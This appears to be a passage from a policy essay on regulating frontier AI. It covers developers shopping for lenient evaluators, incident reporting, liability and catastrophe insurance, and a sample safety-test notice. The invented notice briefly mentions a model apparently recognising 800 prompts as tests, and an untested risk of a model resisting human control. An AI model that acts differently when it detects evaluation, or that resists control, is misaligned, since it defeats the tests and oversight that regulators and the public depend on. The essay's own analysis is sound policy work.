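A developer that chooses its own evaluator can look for a lenient one. Suppose a model has a serious flaw and each of five evaluators has an independent 30% chance of missing it. A regulator who picks one evaluator at random gets a false pass 30% of the time. A developer that can try all five and publish only the best result gets a false pass 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83). The regulator could prevent this by assigning the evaluator and paying it from a levy on the industry, or by making developers register every evaluation before it starts.

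Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint body for safety standards by early 2027. A common standard would make results easier to compare, but the companies would be writing the rules used to judge them. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* argues that independent assessment matters most when errors would be severe, experts dispute the assumptions, or an institution's incentives make its own review hard to trust. All three conditions apply to catastrophic risk from frontier models.

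Rapid incident reporting is meant for legislators and the public, who may assume that a problem is under control because they have heard nothing. A useful rule would cover near misses and require a short public notice first, then technical details once the developer has fixed the weakness. OpenAI now aims to alert its own staff within 30 minutes of a concern, so it could probably send a first notice to a regulator within a day. The law should also punish concealing an incident more heavily than the incident.

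### Making developers pay

Liability requires a company to pay for the harm it causes. Tabarrok argued that companies take better account of the future than politicians do. His example was a retiring farmer who looks after the soil because exhausting it would lower the price of the farm. This incentive covers only costs that fall on the owner. A court cannot collect more than a company has, so once the damage exceeds that amount, a larger disaster costs the owners nothing extra.

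Compulsory insurance could help by giving an insurer a reason to inspect the developer. But a company has less reason to be careful when an insurer bears its losses. Economists call this moral hazard, and it closely resembles risk compensation. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when the insurer's checks outweigh this effect. (Trout works for a company that insures AI, but it did not fund the research.) Insurance against small, frequent pollution seems sometimes to have made companies less careful, while insurance against catastrophic pollution seems to have reduced the harm. Similarly, American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants regularly and sets its prices partly by what the inspectors find.

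Trout compares a weak insurance requirement for AI with a strong one.

| | Weak requirement | Strong requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and businesses that use AI | A few frontier developers |
| Harms covered | Many kinds, mostly small | Named catastrophic risks |
| Amount of cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Who may provide it | Almost any insurer, including the developer's own subsidiary | Financially strong insurers, but not the developer's own subsidiary |

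Trout expects developers to hardly change their behaviour under the weak requirement, because the largest companies would insure themselves through subsidiaries and other insurers would wait for claims before studying the risk. Under the strong one, an insurer with a lot to lose would study each developer closely, but ordinary insurers would probably refuse to provide that much cover. Trout would therefore encourage developers to set up a jointly owned insurer, and threaten to make the insurance industry supply the cover if they did not.

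Even $2 billion is small compared with the damage a catastrophe could do. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the insurer can expect to pay only $2 million a year, because its liability stops at $2 billion. A premium based on its expected losses would reflect one five-hundredth of the expected harm. Trout thinks that, beyond a certain amount, more liability would not make anyone much more careful. If so, insurance cannot be the main protection against the worst cases, and no insurer would exist to pay after human extinction.

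Insurers might also misjudge the price. Trout finds that they have priced known dangers fairly well, even rare ones, but misjudged events nobody had prepared for, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001. He accepts that effective private regulation could crowd out public regulation. It can also lead to public regulation, as when insurers promoted the airbag and then lobbied the government to require it.

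### Rewriting "passed its safety tests"

A short public notice can include several of these ideas. If a developer announces that "Model X has passed its safety tests", readers cannot tell what the testers looked for, how hard they looked, or how long the result will hold. A better notice, with invented details, might read as follows.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Scope | We tested whether version 2.1 would help a person with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. We tested only the public chat service, with its filters on. |
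| Confidence | The model gave no dangerous help in 2,000 attempts. It seemed to recognise 800 of them as tests, so we count only 1,200. If those resemble real requests, we are 95% confident that it fails less than once in 400. |
| Assumptions | We assume that our testers were as skilled and persistent as a small criminal group. We do not claim this for a government weapons programme. |
| Untested risks | We did not test hacking, groups of agents working together, or whether the model would resist human control. |
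| Evaluator | The regulator chose the evaluator and paid for the tests. |
| Expiry | This result expires on 1 June 2027, or earlier if we train the model further, give it new tools or discover a serious failure. |

One in 400 is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after 1,200 tests without a failure. That rate would still allow 2,500 failures in a million requests, so an official might reasonably ask for more tests or closer monitoring before approving the model. Someone who wanted to let the model run a company's computer network would see that the tests provided no evidence about that use. Legislators could see which dangers the developer had not examined. The carbon-tax experiments give some reason to think that this would keep up the demand for stronger rules, because telling people how little a mild policy would achieve restored support for the strict one.

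Nobody appears to have tested such a notice on officials or voters. Developers might also copy the same warnings into every notice until readers ignored them, as people ignore the terms of a software licence. A regulator could prevent this by allowing a developer to offer the model only for the uses that the notice lists as tested, and only until the expiry date.
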